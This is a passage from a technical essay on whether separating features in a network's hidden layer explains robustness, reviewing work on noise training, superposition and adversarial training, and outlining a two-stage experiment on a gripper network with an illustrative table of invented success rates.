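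In *Emergence of Sparse Representations from Noise* (2023), Bricken, Schaeffer and colleagues demonstrated the effect in ReLU networks. They added random noise to images and trained an autoencoder with 10,000 hidden units to rebuild the clean versions. As the noise increased, fewer units responded to each image and individual units specialised in different features, although the training objective did not explicitly reward either change.

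The threshold of the ReLU units explains much of the effect. If a unit's input lies exactly at the threshold, noise switches the unit on half the time. If the input is two noise standard deviations below the threshold, this happens only 2.3% of the time. Units are therefore most reliable when their input stays well below the threshold unless their feature is present. Units with similar incoming weights also receive similar noise, so their errors add up. Two errors of variance 1 have a sum with variance 2 if they are independent, but 4 if they are identical. This favours units that respond to different things.

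When Bricken and colleagues continued training without noise, the units stayed sparse. They still attribute the networks' robustness to the noise training, not to the sparse code. Their result is compatible with the theorems on linear networks, because noise can lead training to one particular representation even though others would be equally robust. Vastola and Rajan (2026), in *A theory of noisy linear recurrent neural network learning dynamics*, likewise found that noise inside a recurrent network strongly affects which of many equivalent solutions it learns.

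Noise training is also a strong rival explanation in practice. Wiemann and Saydjari (2026), in *Interleaved Noise Injection Improves Clean, Corrupted, and OOD Performance*, alternated between clean and noisy training phases and improved accuracy on corrupted images in two kinds of architecture, without trying to separate any factors. A separated network trained with noise needs to beat a noise-trained baseline like this one, not just a network trained on clean images.

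For adversarial attacks, the evidence suggests that superposition and vulnerability affect each other. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, trained small networks to store 100 features in 20 dimensions. They varied superposition by changing how often each feature was active, and networks with more superposition were generally more vulnerable. Adversarial training, which makes networks more robust, also reduced superposition. Changing how often features occur also changes the test data, which could confound the first result, but Gorton and Lewis argue that this should have weakened the effect, not created it. Adversarially trained networks were also often more robust than expected from their level of superposition, so something else must have helped.

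The experiments on the full-sized ResNet18 could test only whether robust training changes the representation. Sparse autoencoders reconstructed the activity of robust networks more accurately, which suggests less superposition. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) also reports that using diffusion models, which generate images, in adversarial training made classifiers more robust and their activity easier to reconstruct from sparse features.

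However, a network's activity can become easier to rebuild because the network represents less. Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, gave small networks 30 strong features and 70 weak ones. Adversarial training made them drop exactly the 70 weak features at all four levels of sparsity tested, while ordinary training made them drop none at two of those levels. The remaining features overlapped less because there were fewer of them. Similarly, a gripper's network could appear to separate size from position when it has stopped representing position.

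Disturbances during training do not always make units respond to separate features. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) reports that dropout reduced the effective number of features by up to half, while earlier work found that dropout makes single units respond to more features. The proposed explanation is that each feature spreads over several units so that it is not lost when some of them are dropped, which leaves room for fewer features. Dropout can therefore make individual units look less separated even though the network as a whole looks less crowded.

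Qian and Pehlevan (2026), in *Efficiency and robustness partition the solution space for memory in recurrent networks*, studied networks that had to reproduce a number after a delay. A network can hold the number steadily along one direction, or pass it through a chain of directions that amplify it just in time for the readout. The chain uses less total activity but also amplifies noise, so limiting activity can make a recurrent network less robust and is not necessarily a neutral control. In the networks with the least activity, the directions with the most variance were not those with the most influence on the output, so an angle based on high-variance directions could miss the ones that most affect the output.

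### A worked experiment

A builder who suspects that separation makes the gripper robust can test this in two stages. Both use a hidden layer of 64 units, a linear readout for grip width, and simulated scenes in which size and position vary independently.

The first stage changes the representation after training. The builder takes a network whose size and position directions are perpendicular, multiplies the hidden activity by an invertible matrix M and multiplies the readout's weights by the inverse of M. The output on clean images stays exactly the same. Three versions are enough:

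1. The original network, with M equal to the identity.
2. A rotation, which mixes size and position across units but keeps their directions perpendicular.
3. A skew, which brings the two directions to 30 degrees apart while keeping the total variance of the activity the same.

Noise in the image should affect all three versions equally, and any difference would indicate a programming error. Noise added to the hidden activity after the multiplication should affect the first two equally and double the output noise in the third, if the original readout pointed along the size direction. For a linear readout, this follows from the leakage calculation, so the experiment tests whether the difference matters at realistic noise levels. If gripping success barely changes when the noise doubles, the angle does not explain this gripper's robustness.

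The second stage tests separation during training. The builder trains networks on clean or noisy images, with a penalty that holds the angle at either 30 or 80 degrees. The penalty has the same strength in all four groups, so its presence cannot explain a difference between them. Holding the angle at 30 degrees is essential when the images are noisy, because noise might otherwise widen it. The success rates in the table are invented to show the patterns that would distinguish the two explanations.

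| Training images | Angle | Success in noise if only separation helps | Success in noise if only noise training helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 30° | 60% | 60% |
| Clean | 80° | 75% | 60% |
| Noisy | 30° | 60% | 75% |
| Noisy | 80° | 75% | 75% |

All groups need the same architecture, number of training steps and total variance at the hidden layer. The builder compares checkpoints that do equally well on clean images and tests them with the same noise. Refitted readouts should recover position equally well in every group, because a network that has discarded position could satisfy the angle penalty without separating anything. The report should also include the overlap between neighbouring sizes and the length of the readout's weights, in case the penalty changed these too.

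The number of seeds needed depends on how much results vary between training runs. If success in noise has a standard deviation of 3 percentage points across seeds, detecting a 3-point difference between two groups with 80% probability takes about 17 seeds per group, so 20 would leave a small margin. Testing whether separation helps less after noise training means comparing two differences, which takes about twice as many seeds for an effect of the same size. A pilot with five seeds per group can give a rough estimate of the variation.

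Before the main run, the builder should choose the noise level, the score and the smallest benefit that would justify the extra work, for example 3 points. With 20 seeds per group, a measured difference of zero between the two angles would have a 95% confidence interval of about ±1.9 points, which rules out a 3-point benefit. Getting that result with both clean and noisy training would be evidence against separation as the cause. With only three seeds per group, the interval would be almost ±7 points, too wide to rule out a 3-point benefit.

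The conclusion would apply only to the noise tested. Testing robustness to distractors and failed units requires repeating the comparison, once with a second object in view and once with units removed, while keeping the readouts frozen. The rotated network from the first stage is the most useful comparison for failed units because it has the same angle as the original but spreads size and position over different units.
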